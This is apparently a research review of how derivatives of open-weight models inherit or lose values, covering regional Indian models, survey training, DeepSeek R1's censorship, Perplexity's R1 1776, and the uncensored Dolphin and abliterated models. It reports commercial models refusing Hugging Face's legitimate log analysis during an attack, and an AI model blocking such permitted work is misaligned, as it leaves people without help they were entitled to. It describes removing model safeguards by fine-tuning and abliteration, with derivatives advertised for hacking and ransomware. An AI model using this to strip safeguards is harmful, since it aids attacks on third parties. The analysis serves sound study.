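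GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, answered differently depending on how it was tested. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between responses, it picked a different one in all eight comparisons. Its own written answer was about legal options and safety. In all 18 configurations with enough data to tell, swapping the order of two options changed how often models chose each one.

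#### Stable values or many

Some researchers nevertheless argue that models have coherent values. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices fitted consistent rankings, more so in larger models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested that idea by placing such choices inside tasks like writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Across 1.2 million choices, five models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order whatever the task. But the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks.

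*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. It compares the answers of 106 models, each given 150,000 queries, with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models' answers varied from one query to the next, but around a stable centre, and most models differed more from every country than any two countries differed from each other. The paper argues that prompts can shift some of these values, while others change only with retraining. Part of its evidence that models' views are persistent is weak, though, because it comes from a task of guessing the emoji in a tweet, and repeated wrong guesses don't reveal a value.

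The size of such gaps also depends on how researchers measure them. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that comparisons with the same survey changed significantly according to whether a model reasoned before answering and how the researcher sampled its replies.

Researchers have a similar disagreement about political quizzes. Röttger and colleagues questioned them because a model's answers can change with the wording and because users don't normally make it pick from a list. Rozado replied that the results were consistent. For the 24 chat models he tested, a quiz score typically varied by only about 7% between attempts, despite random changes to the text around each question. The other quizzes showed a left lean, but the Nolan Test placed most models in the centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) also found a left lean without giving models a list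 of answers. It had eight models role-play over several turns, and all but xAI's Grok leaned left.

The best-supported position falls between these views. A broad lean that appears in quizzes, free text and role-play is a real feature of a model's behavior, but an exact score or a single profile of ten values mostly describes how the model behaves under one test.

Comparing a derivative with its base model is more reliable than scoring the derivative alone. A tester can put the same questions to both models in several settings and look for a difference that stays in the same direction. Even then, the difference may not come from the opinions in the new data. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a third set of economics answers, written to be balanced, and that model also moved to the right of the original. Without this third model, they would have attributed the whole rightward shift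 of the model trained on free-market answers to those answers.

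## Survey comparisons: whether national and regional models hold local values

Governments and companies adapt open-weight models to serve a language or a region, and they often promise more than fluency. The developers of the Hindi model Nanda wrote that it would "usher in a culturally-aware AI era". If such models held local values, open weights would give people outside the United States and China a real say over the AI they use. The experiments on inherited values give reason to doubt that they do, since a model's defaults tend to survive training that doesn't target them. Opinion surveys offer a way to check whether these models hold local values.

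### Comparing a model with a country

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, politics and work. A researcher can ask a model the same question many times, or read the probability the model assigns to each option, and compare the result with a country's answers.

Researchers mostly use two kinds of score. The first is a similarity that equals 1 when the model and the country choose every option in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no answers in common. It ignores the order of the options. The second, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. On a ten-point scale it is

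distance = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₉ − G₉|) ÷ 9

where F₁ is the share of people who answered 1, F₂ the share who answered 2 or lower, and so on, and G is the same for the model. Suppose half a country answers 1, half answers 10, and the model always answers 5. The averages almost agree (5.5 and 5), but the distance is 0.5, halfway to the worst possible score.

Survey results depend on the prompt as much as on the formula. A researcher can ask a model for its own answer or have it play a described person. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) instead had models imagine surveying ten people and report the replies, because models agree too readily when asked directly. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models often give neutral or cautious answers to direct questions.

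Even then, the models' answers to reworded questions correlated less with each other than repeated samples of human respondents did (0.66 to 0.84). Rystrøm and colleagues also compared language skill with cultural fit in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models fitted local opinion better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's did so only in English, which makes fluency poor evidence about a model's values.

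### Six Indian models and six global ones

The most thorough test of regional models concerns India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones, including the models that several of the Indian ones were built from. Two of its four tasks were about values and two were about everyday practices.

The first task used ten questions from the World Values Survey that place a country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Each model answered every question 100 times. On this map, the average American respondent was closer to India than any of the six Indian models was.

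That finding comes from the default prompts, which were in English, didn't mention India, and told the model, for example, that it was "an average human being". Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global ones about 20% closer to India and the Indian ones only 6%. Under some prompts, the largest Indian model, Sarvam-M, was closer to India than the United States is. But it was made from a model by the French company Mistral, and that model was closer still.

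#### Ninety-four disputed questions

For the second task, Agarwal and colleagues took 94 questions from international polls by the Pew Research Center on which Indian and American opinion diverge. They scored each model's lean as

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

so that −1 is fully American and +1 fully Indian. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, slightly more American than its starting model. Two other Indian models, Krutrim and Nanda, also leaned towards American opinion, and the remaining three were close to neutral. None leaned significantly towards India.

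One survey question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents, 30% called it very good and 17% very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, while 63% of American respondents chose that answer.

Regional training looks more successful in the raw similarities. The table compares four Indian models with their starting models. The last two columns come from the tasks about practices: 46 multiple-choice questions on Indian customs, and 29 scenarios in which the model judges whether someone's behaviour would be acceptable in India.

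| Starting model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Correct on Indian customs | Correct on Indian etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
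| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |

Each of the four Indian models is closer to Indian opinion than its parent model is. Indian and American opinion have an average similarity of 0.48, so on these questions Aryabhatta, Airavata, Gajendra and Nanda (0.54) were better proxies for Indians than Americans were. The claim about the average American therefore holds for the map but not for the 94 questions.

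The same models also moved closer to American opinion, so the shift probably doesn't reflect Indian values. A model that spreads its answers evenly over the options will look fairly similar to almost any country. On a question about how dangerous Iran's government is, an even split would score above 0.85 for similarity to Indian opinion. The researchers also averaged each model's answers over different orderings of the options, so a weak model that always picked the first option would seem to have evenly spread opinions.

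#### Customs and etiquette

On customs, Sarvam-M's 2-point drop amounts to about one question and means little. Gajendra's 12-point drop is more serious. On etiquette, Sarvam-M fell from 61% to 35%, a loss of seven or eight of the 29 scenarios that leaves it close to chance (33%). For example, it classed passing the salt with the left hand as acceptable, while its starting model correctly classed it as rude.

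Part of that fall looks like general damage to the model. Even when the prompt stated the relevant rule, Sarvam-M scored 14 points lower than its starting model on Indian scenarios and 11 points lower on American ones. The comparisons are also imperfect because some Indian developers started from a pretrained model, while the researchers tested its instruction-tuned version.

The models are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and two of them are derived from Llama 2, released in 2023. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the models are prototypes for much larger national projects. The results are good reason for concern about those projects, but they aren't enough to predict how the projects will turn out.

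#### A writing study with 115 people

Survey scores would matter less if regional models still helped people write in their own way. Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indian participants write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and ask a boss for leave in writing. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

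The researchers then measured how closely the assisted essays resembled the unassisted ones. Average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M, a real but very small advantage for the Indian model. Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a food or public figure was non-Indian 92% of the time, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue.

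When one sentence in the prompt said that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, but the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure ("spices that tell a story"). Similarity rose only to 0.578. The added sentence corrected the facts that regional training had not, but it hardly changed the style.

### Training on survey answers

Most regional developers train on general text and conversations. Three studies from September 2026 trained models directly on survey answers, and all three found gains.

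Czolgowski and Iyasele (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked three models to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10, answering as members of 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. The five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, portrayed least accurately were all American. The researchers then trained an adapter for Bielik on 1,180 answers from those groups to questions that weren't about religion, which took under 15 minutes. Bielik's average distance from the five groups fell from 0.34 to 0.28, an improvement of 16.8%.

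The researchers interpret this as cultural learning, because the adapter never saw a question about religion. But Bielik also got 50% worse at portraying Chinese respondents, who are mostly secular, and the five groups it portrayed worst were now all older Chinese people. The adapter seems to have made Bielik give higher numbers for every group, which improved its portrayal of Americans and of Slovaks, who stood in for Poles because the survey had no recent Polish data. The same treatment failed on a small Qwen model, whose distance from its five Chinese target groups rose by 13.9%.

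In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) worked on a larger scale, training models on 100,000 survey answers from 12 countries and testing them on six held-out questions. The models played individual respondents, and accuracy was the share of answers they predicted exactly. Preference optimisation on the survey data raised the accuracy of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter derivative of Llama, from 49.7% to 57.9%. Either supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 38.4% to about 53%.

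Always giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of the person or country, would score 52.6%. Qwen's gain of more than 14 points only brought it level with that baseline. Tulu did somewhat better, but its answers varied only half as much as real people's. For Nigeria, the spread was 11% of the human spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries in the test.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found the same trade-off in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Training on answers from 14 countries improved the models' fit by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made the answers a model gave for people from different countries more alike. The difference between those answers was 17.5 to 31 points before training and less than 11 after, compared with 37.9 among real respondents. Asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly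 all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of respondents said they trusted such people somewhat.

These gains in score are real, but much of the improvement comes from safer guesses. A model can get closer to a country's answers by learning the most common response to each question, without learning who disagrees or why.

#### Open-ended answers

None of the three studies tested whether the gains carry over when a model writes freely. The closest evidence is from *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), published in October. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in questionnaires, then wrote answers to realistic dilemmas and ranked the values behind each answer.

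The researchers compared these people with ordinary, regional and culturally fine-tuned models. Random samples of real participants represented the community better than the models did, even when the models played its members. This was true of both open-ended answers and questionnaires. Some of the survey gains could still carry over, since models can improve and still fall short of real participants. But no one has yet shown that a survey-trained model gives Nigerians or Poles more fitting advice.

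### What a regional model inherits besides stances

A national model also inherits things from its base model that no opinion survey would detect. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists five inheritances: what the model knows, how it splits text into tokens, its cultural defaults, hidden contents such as memorised documents, and its licence. For example, the Llama 3.1 licence requires the name of a published derivative to begin with "Llama". The full name of Nanda, which descends from an earlier Llama, is Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat.

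Câmara measures only the second of these. A model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, comes with the base model, and changing it means retraining the layer that reads them. Many companies charge by the token, and a model can hold only so many at once. The cost of using a language is

premium = tokens needed in that language ÷ tokens needed for the same text in English

Câmara compared how many tokens the same text needs in 31 languages, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With the tokenizer of an early Mistral model, Hindi needed 5.5 times as many tokens as English. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer, Hindi needed only 1.5 times as many, but Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, still needed 6.8 times as many. A Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese needed only 0.64 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English. It also needed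 fewer tokens than the global tokenizers for Guarani and Quechua, but it could not represent much of the text in non-Latin scripts.

An Ethiopian ministry could therefore change a foreign model's opinions by adapting it and still pay several times the English price for each answer. The study uses one legal text, so the ratios may differ somewhat for everyday language, though hardly enough to remove a gap that large.

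The evidence for the other inheritances comes from other people's research. The claim about cultural defaults is too strong, because a little one-sided data can change a model's opinions. Câmara also founded a company developing an alternative architecture, and so has an interest in the conclusion that adapting foreign models isn't enough.

### Why regional training changes so little

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of local data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on machine-translated English instructions and used little text originally written in Indian languages. An answer written for Americans can keep its assumptions when translated into Hindi. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare a model trained on translated text with one trained on native text. Quantity alone can't be the obstacle to changing survey answers, since about a thousand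 survey answers were enough to shift Bielik.

Choices made in pretraining could also explain the American lean. Krutrim's developer appears to have trained it from scratch, yet it leans American about as much as Sarvam-M does. If so, Krutrim's lean came from its mix of training text rather than from another developer's weights.

Ziaei found, however, that much of the loss of variety happens after pretraining. The pretrained Llama 3.1's answers had 1.22 times the spread of real respondents' answers, and instruction tuning cut this to 0.59 times. The pretrained model also matched the human distributions better than its official chat version did, although it predicted slightly fewer individual answers exactly. A regional developer who starts from a chat model may be starting with one that has already lost much of its variety.

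*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their home countries, and that changing the language of the prompt makes little difference. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), however, found that prompt language can steer models significantly. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's test, the gap between the Chinese-made Qwen and Chinese respondents on the question about God was the largest for any pairing of model and country. A single question can't refute a general pattern, but it does show that a model's origin is an unreliable guide to its values.

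The best explanation is that developers aimed for fluency. According to Agarwal and colleagues, developers judge regional models mainly on language tasks, so a model could pass their tests without any change in its values. In work by Jinnai, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, the content of the training data mattered more than its language. A model trained on English text about Japanese moral norms fitted Japanese morality better than one trained on Japanese text about Western norms.

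Collecting local users' preferences may not fix this either. When Yao and colleagues examined people's reasons for preferring one answer to another in conversations about values and controversies, 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values. A company could collect thousands of preferences from Indian users and mostly learn which answers they find helpful.

### Objections to the survey method

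A country's average can hide large differences among its people. In the four Asian communities, differences between demographic groups within a culture averaged 0.306 on a scale of basic values, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) likewise found widely varying preferences within each country, while 21 models mostly gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. Because values vary among Indians, a model can match the Indian average without matching the values of most Indians.

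Survey answers are also a weak guide to behavior. Yao and colleagues used participants' questionnaire answers to predict which of two values each would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, however, reports that survey answers predicted choices in matching scenarios for most of the values it covers. Both findings can be true if surveys capture broad tendencies but not what someone does when two values conflict. A model's good survey score would then be a poor predictor of the advice it gives on caring for a parent or leaving a job.

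People describe their community differently from themselves, which further complicates these comparisons. In almost every culture Yao and colleagues studied, models came closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants believed themselves. The models also represented adults under 45 better than older people, and in Singapore they represented the three largest ethnic groups better than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

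Matching the majority can fail minorities even when the measurement is sound. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, survey training improved Qwen models' overall fit but lowered their fit with one Nigerian profile from 51.5 to 37.6. In the Indian poll on military rule, 53% of respondents called it somewhat or very good and 28% called it bad. A model trained to give the majority's answer would tell everyone, including the 28%, that military rule is good. Sarvam-M's near-certain "very bad" matches Indian opinion poorly, but its makers might reasonably prefer that answer. Whether models should aim to match a population at all is a separate dispute.

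## Case reports: DeepSeek R1's censorship and the Dolphin models

The developers of regional models mostly wanted fluency. Perplexity, an American AI search company, and Eric Hartford, an independent developer, instead changed models because they objected to the models' values. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. Hartford makes the Dolphin models, which rarely refuse a request.

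### What R1 wouldn't discuss

R1 is a reasoning model, so it normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. After DeepSeek released it in January 2025, users noticed that it often refused to answer questions about subjects such as Taiwan or recited the Chinese government's position.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) calls this "local" censorship because it is specific to one developer's model. The paper distinguishes it from refusals that most developers' models share, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of an earlier set of questions on sensitive Chinese topics, because many of them asked for something harmful. R1's refusals of those questions were therefore poor evidence of Chinese censorship.

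To get better questions, the researchers started from 1,965 articles, archived by the news organisation China Digital Times, that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They drew up 96 sensitive topics and collected questions about them, about 90% from Reddit and Twitter and the rest from GPT-4o. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

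R1 refused only 2.7% of these questions outright and answered the other 97.3% with stock answers favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been Chinese territory and that reunification would surely come. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, because their original collection contained only questions that R1 had censored. R1 censored every new question on 66 topics and at least two-thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, the topic it censored least. These rates apply to subjects that Chinese censors already care about, not to questions about China in general.

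When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Some decrease was likely, because the researchers had selected the questions for their effect in English. But the rate in Chinese barely fell, so DeepSeek's training probably covered Korean and Farsi less thoroughly.

R1 also summarised and translated the deleted articles with no sign of censorship. When the researchers got it to reason before answering, it gave full answers to 97.9% of the questions. DeepSeek's training had changed how R1 responded to certain questions but had not removed the underlying knowledge, so someone modifying the model could still bring it out.

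Lin describes additional filters on DeepSeek's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers in the company's own app about subjects such as the 1989 protests. People who download the weights avoid those filters, but the model keeps its trained behaviour.

### Whether smaller models inherit the censorship

DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it distilled from R1 by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Naseh and colleagues asked these six and two other Chinese models the same questions.

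| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100% (the researchers chose questions it censored) |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |
| The six models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The choice of questions exaggerates the gap between V3 and R1, but a gap this wide suggests that DeepSeek strengthened the censorship while training R1. QwQ was much stricter on Alibaba's website than when the researchers ran it themselves, so its low score doesn't apply to the website version.

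The distilled models seem to have lost almost all of R1's censorship, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite result. The study used a program that gets a model to list subjects it avoids, then checks each subject with six requests. A subject counts as refused if the model declines at least three. To validate the method, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu 3, whose developers published their refusal training data, and it found 83% of the 36 topics in that data.

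The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the comparison is a distilled model built on Llama. It refused every group of China-related topics tested, while the original Llama refused none. Naseh and colleagues had found that the distilled Llama of that size censored only 0.15% of their questions.

The conflict may come from how each team ran the model. R1 mostly censors when it skips its reasoning, and some software makes it reason before every answer. If Naseh and colleagues' software did this to the distilled models, it would have hidden most of the censorship. This is a guess, and Rager and colleagues' results complicate it. Their distilled model skipped its reasoning before 96% of its refusals, but when they made it do so on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning therefore seems to accompany censorship more than it causes it. Until someone runs both sets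 of questions under the same settings, it isn't safe to conclude that distillation removes censorship.

Distillation can pass on censorship when the training data contains it. Naseh and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning examples and added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. A small Qwen model trained on the mixture censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other Chinese topics. With only ten added examples, the model censored 82% of the questions, or 98.5% when all ten were plain refusals. Scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. A developer who distils a Chinese model for its mathematical skill could therefore acquire the Chinese government's positions from 3% of the data, and the usual benchmarks would not reveal it.

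### Perplexity's corrected version

Perplexity released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776* page. The number is the year of the American Declaration of Independence. eWeek reports that Perplexity wanted R1's reasoning ability but felt unable to use it "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". The release text, which Ollama reproduces in its catalogue, gives a practical example in which a user asks how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, and R1 responds with Beijing's policy on Taiwan instead of answering.

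*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity made an uncensored version of R1. Human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity used a classifier to find 40,000 prompts on those topics, prepared a factual answer with reasoning for each prompt, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. Unlike abliteration, this method gives the model new answers, so Perplexity had to decide what a factual answer was for each topic.

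Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in the model card for *R1 1776*. It used human annotators and AI judges to check for evasive or overly sanitised answers on more than 1,000 examples, and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before. An outside test supports the company on freedom from refusals. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 questions.

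R1 1776's accuracy is more doubtful. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those the original R1 gave when prompted to reason first. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58.2% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. For instance, R1 1776 wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in 1989 and had co-written the manifesto Charter 08. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. An AI judge can be wrong about such details, and a forced choice doesn't show the size of the difference, which may be small. Still, both judges favored the original overall, so the comparison gives no evidence that retraining made R1 more accurate than it already was when it reasoned.

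The researchers also found that the original R1's answers were closer than R1 1776's to those of o3-mini-high 69.8% of the time, and they suggest that R1 1776 may be less neutral. This comparison is weaker because it treats one American company's model as the neutral standard, but it raises the possibility that Perplexity's training introduced its own slant.

Neither study measured that slant directly. Ko's abliterated Qwen, described earlier, still answered that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic after it had stopped refusing. Perplexity may have changed R1 1776's stances as well as its refusals, because it fine-tuned the model on written answers, and such training shifts stances easily. Asking R1 and R1 1776 Ko's questions would show whether the stances changed, and in which direction.

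### An 8-bit copy brings the refusals back

Rager and colleagues ran their program on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model refused none of the China-related topics. A copy with its weights stored at 8 bits refused ten groups of these topics, including human rights, Covid-19 and the Chinese political system. When both were asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the protests, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and declined to answer.

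They don't establish why this happened, but rounding could explain it. If the compressed format stores weights in steps of 0.01 and fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.500 to 0.503, both values round to 0.50 and the compressed copy loses the change. Other weights would cross a rounding boundary and move by a full step, which makes the overall effect hard to predict. Fine-tuning that changes many weights slightly would be most at risk.

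An engineer at Perplexity confirmed to the researchers that its public service had been giving customers the quantised version, while the company had evaluated the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release. Naseh and colleagues got their perfect result from the same service, which is consistent with the engineer's account if they used the service after the fix.

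For some part of those seven weeks, DeepSeek's restrictions were in effect in a product whose makers had paid to remove them and whose users had been told they were gone. The people who compressed the model had unintentionally undone the modifier's work, without any action by DeepSeek. This risk is more serious because quantised copies are the fastest-growing kind of derivative by download count.

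Perplexity's fix to its own service did not change compressed copies elsewhere. Ollama has recorded 405,500 downloads of R1 1776, and the model's Hugging Face page links to 12 quantised versions. Artificial Analysis lists no public service that now offers the model, so people who still want it have to run a copy or find someone who will. Rager and colleagues tested only one compression method at one level, so the refusals might not return in copies compressed differently. Anyone with a compressed copy could check by asking it about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

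### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Hartford was uncensoring models well before R1 existed. His 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*, explains several chat models that he had retrained to stop refusing. He traces the refusals to OpenAI. Other developers had trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals, and the models learned to refuse too. He describes the inherited values as those of American popular culture and law, with a progressive political bias.

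He calls OpenAI's choices "pretty good" for general purposes, and he thinks a popular, public-facing chatbot should certainly resist explaining how to build a bomb. He gives four reasons for making uncensored models anyway.

One of his arguments is cultural. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he writes, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. This supports making many models with different values, but it doesn't by itself support making uncensored ones, because removing a model's refusals doesn't make it Christian or Muslim.

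Hartford's answer, which he calls composability, is that people can add the values they want only if they start from a model without any. The experiments described earlier count against this, since both Rozado and Graham and colleagues gave models new political leanings without first removing OpenAI's training. A model without values may not exist either, because pretraining data carries its own norms and omissions, as Lin points out. Hartford's argument is stronger when limited to refusals, since a group that wants its model to discuss something the original developer forbade does have to remove that refusal.

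Hartford also argues that refusals obstruct legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. A serious example came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that safety guardrails on commercial models blocked the company's requests to analyse its logs, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This supports Hartford's complaint about refusals, but it supports his remedy less strongly, because an ordinary open-weight model was enough.

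Hartford's remaining argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares a model to a car, a knife or a lighter, and holds users responsible for what they do with it. The comparison is persuasive for someone who alters a model and keeps it at home, but Hartford publishes his models for anyone to download, and owning a computer doesn't settle what a person may distribute to others.

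Hartford removed both refusals and "biased answers" from his training data. A reader commenting below the essay accepts that refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but asks how Hartford would identify bias, and whether he would just be adding his own in some other direction. The essay gives no test for bias, so Hartford decided what counted as biased. Perplexity made the same kind of decision when it prepared its factual answers.

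### Dolphin and the Venice commission

Hartford later created the Dolphin models and founded a group called Cognitive Computations. Its stated values include freedom, democratising AI and "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the Second Amendment. Hartford's essay had complained that American culture isn't the only one, yet both his group and Perplexity borrowed language from the founding of the United States for their projects.

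10a Labs attributes 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face to Hartford, including compressed copies, and many of the applications it found run on Dolphin. It also found 110 software projects that connect various uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical knowledge can talk to them. Hartford's essay had made an exception for easily accessible public chatbots, but he can't hold anyone to it once he has published a model.

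Hartford made the Dolphin model that Venice.ai commissioned by fine-tuning Mistral's Small 24B and directly editing its weights. Venice reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. The company sells access to 144 models, and its catalogue has included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as uncensored models. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored text model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play.

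Customers can therefore choose between OpenAI's restrictions and almost none on the same service. This is close to what Hartford asked for, although the models differ in how much they refuse rather than in which community's values they reflect. Other developers have built 77 projects on Venice's service or its Dolphin model, including chatbots, coding assistants, and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Mistral trained the model, Venice paid for the change, and Hartford made it, but none of them necessarily wanted that use.

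### What other makers and researchers think

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed Heretic, the automated tool behind the surge in uncensored models. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) cites research from a US counterterrorism centre showing that abliterated models now outnumber uncensored models made in other ways.

Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Weidmann calls safety training censorship. Weidmann told the news site Transformer that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. This description is right about the main effect but leaves out the side effects that Fafuła found and the stances that survive the edit.

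Some sellers give a more specific purpose. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified versions of models such as GLM-5.3 for offensive security work and testing. Its co-founder says defenders need to imitate attackers in order to "move as fast as possible". Critics worry that attackers can buy the same access.

In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues provided the scientific basis for such tools by finding that a small part of a model's internal activity could determine whether it refused a request. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, is more critical. He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the finished models to everyone. Developers mostly build on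 the models that are simplest to install, which supports his view.

### Restoring truth or removing safety

Perplexity and Hartford both use the word "uncensored", yet people tend to describe R1 1776 as restoring the truth and Dolphin as removing safety. Truth is a poor way to distinguish them, because working instructions for ransomware are as true as an honest history of 1989, and R1 1776 made at least some factual errors that the original R1 did not.

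Agreement among developers is a better guide, and Naseh and colleagues rely on it when they treat a refusal as local if other models don't share it. It helps identify unusual rules but can't show that a common rule is justified, particularly when all three models that screened their questions were American. If all three refused Hartford's novelist, he or she could still have a fair complaint.

The most important difference between refusals is who an answer would harm. R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square protects a government from criticism, while a model's refusal to write ransomware protects people who have no say in what the user does. By this standard, "removing safety" fairly describes a Dolphin model that helps with fraud, but not one that writes a villain's dialogue.

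The projects also differed in scope. Perplexity targeted about 300 political topics, and even the 8-bit copy of its model, like the original, refused requests about weapons, self-harm and fraud. Hartford and Weidmann set out to remove all refusals. Someone who approves of Perplexity's aim can accept nearly everything it changed, but a novelist who downloads an abliterated model gets one that will also help with ransomware.

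The fact that a state wrote one set of rules and companies wrote the other matters less, at least to users outside China, because a user in Poland, for example, had no vote on either. But Chinese law left DeepSeek little choice, whereas OpenAI could have decided differently.

These two cases are prominent, and their makers have said unusually much about their work, so they can't show why most of the thousand or so people who publish uncensored models do it, or how their users behave. The cases also differ in almost every respect, including the base model, method and purpose. R1's refusals returned at 8 bits, which proves that compression can undo a modifier's work, but not that it often does. Nobody has reported the same test on Dolphin.

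The two descriptions can also apply to a single model. Removing all the refusals from a Chinese model frees it both to discuss 1989 and to help with an attack, whichever the modifier intended. Stokel-Walker lists derivatives of the newer Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek 4.1, including several that their makers advertise for hacking. The makers of one claim to have tested it by having it write working ransomware.

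## Trials of safeguards built to survive modification

Perplexity could get R1 to discuss Tiananmen Square because DeepSeek had trained the model to avoid the subject without removing the relevant information. Refusal training generally teaches a model which requests to decline but does not erase the facts needed to answer them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place.

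Removing the refusals therefore takes few examples, because it means changing only the model's behavior, without teaching it any biology or chemistry. The wrapper metaphor applies to knowledge and skills, and doesn't imply that the model underneath is neutral.

Researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards harder to train away, to spread them through more of its behaviour, and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

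### Training a model to resist retraining

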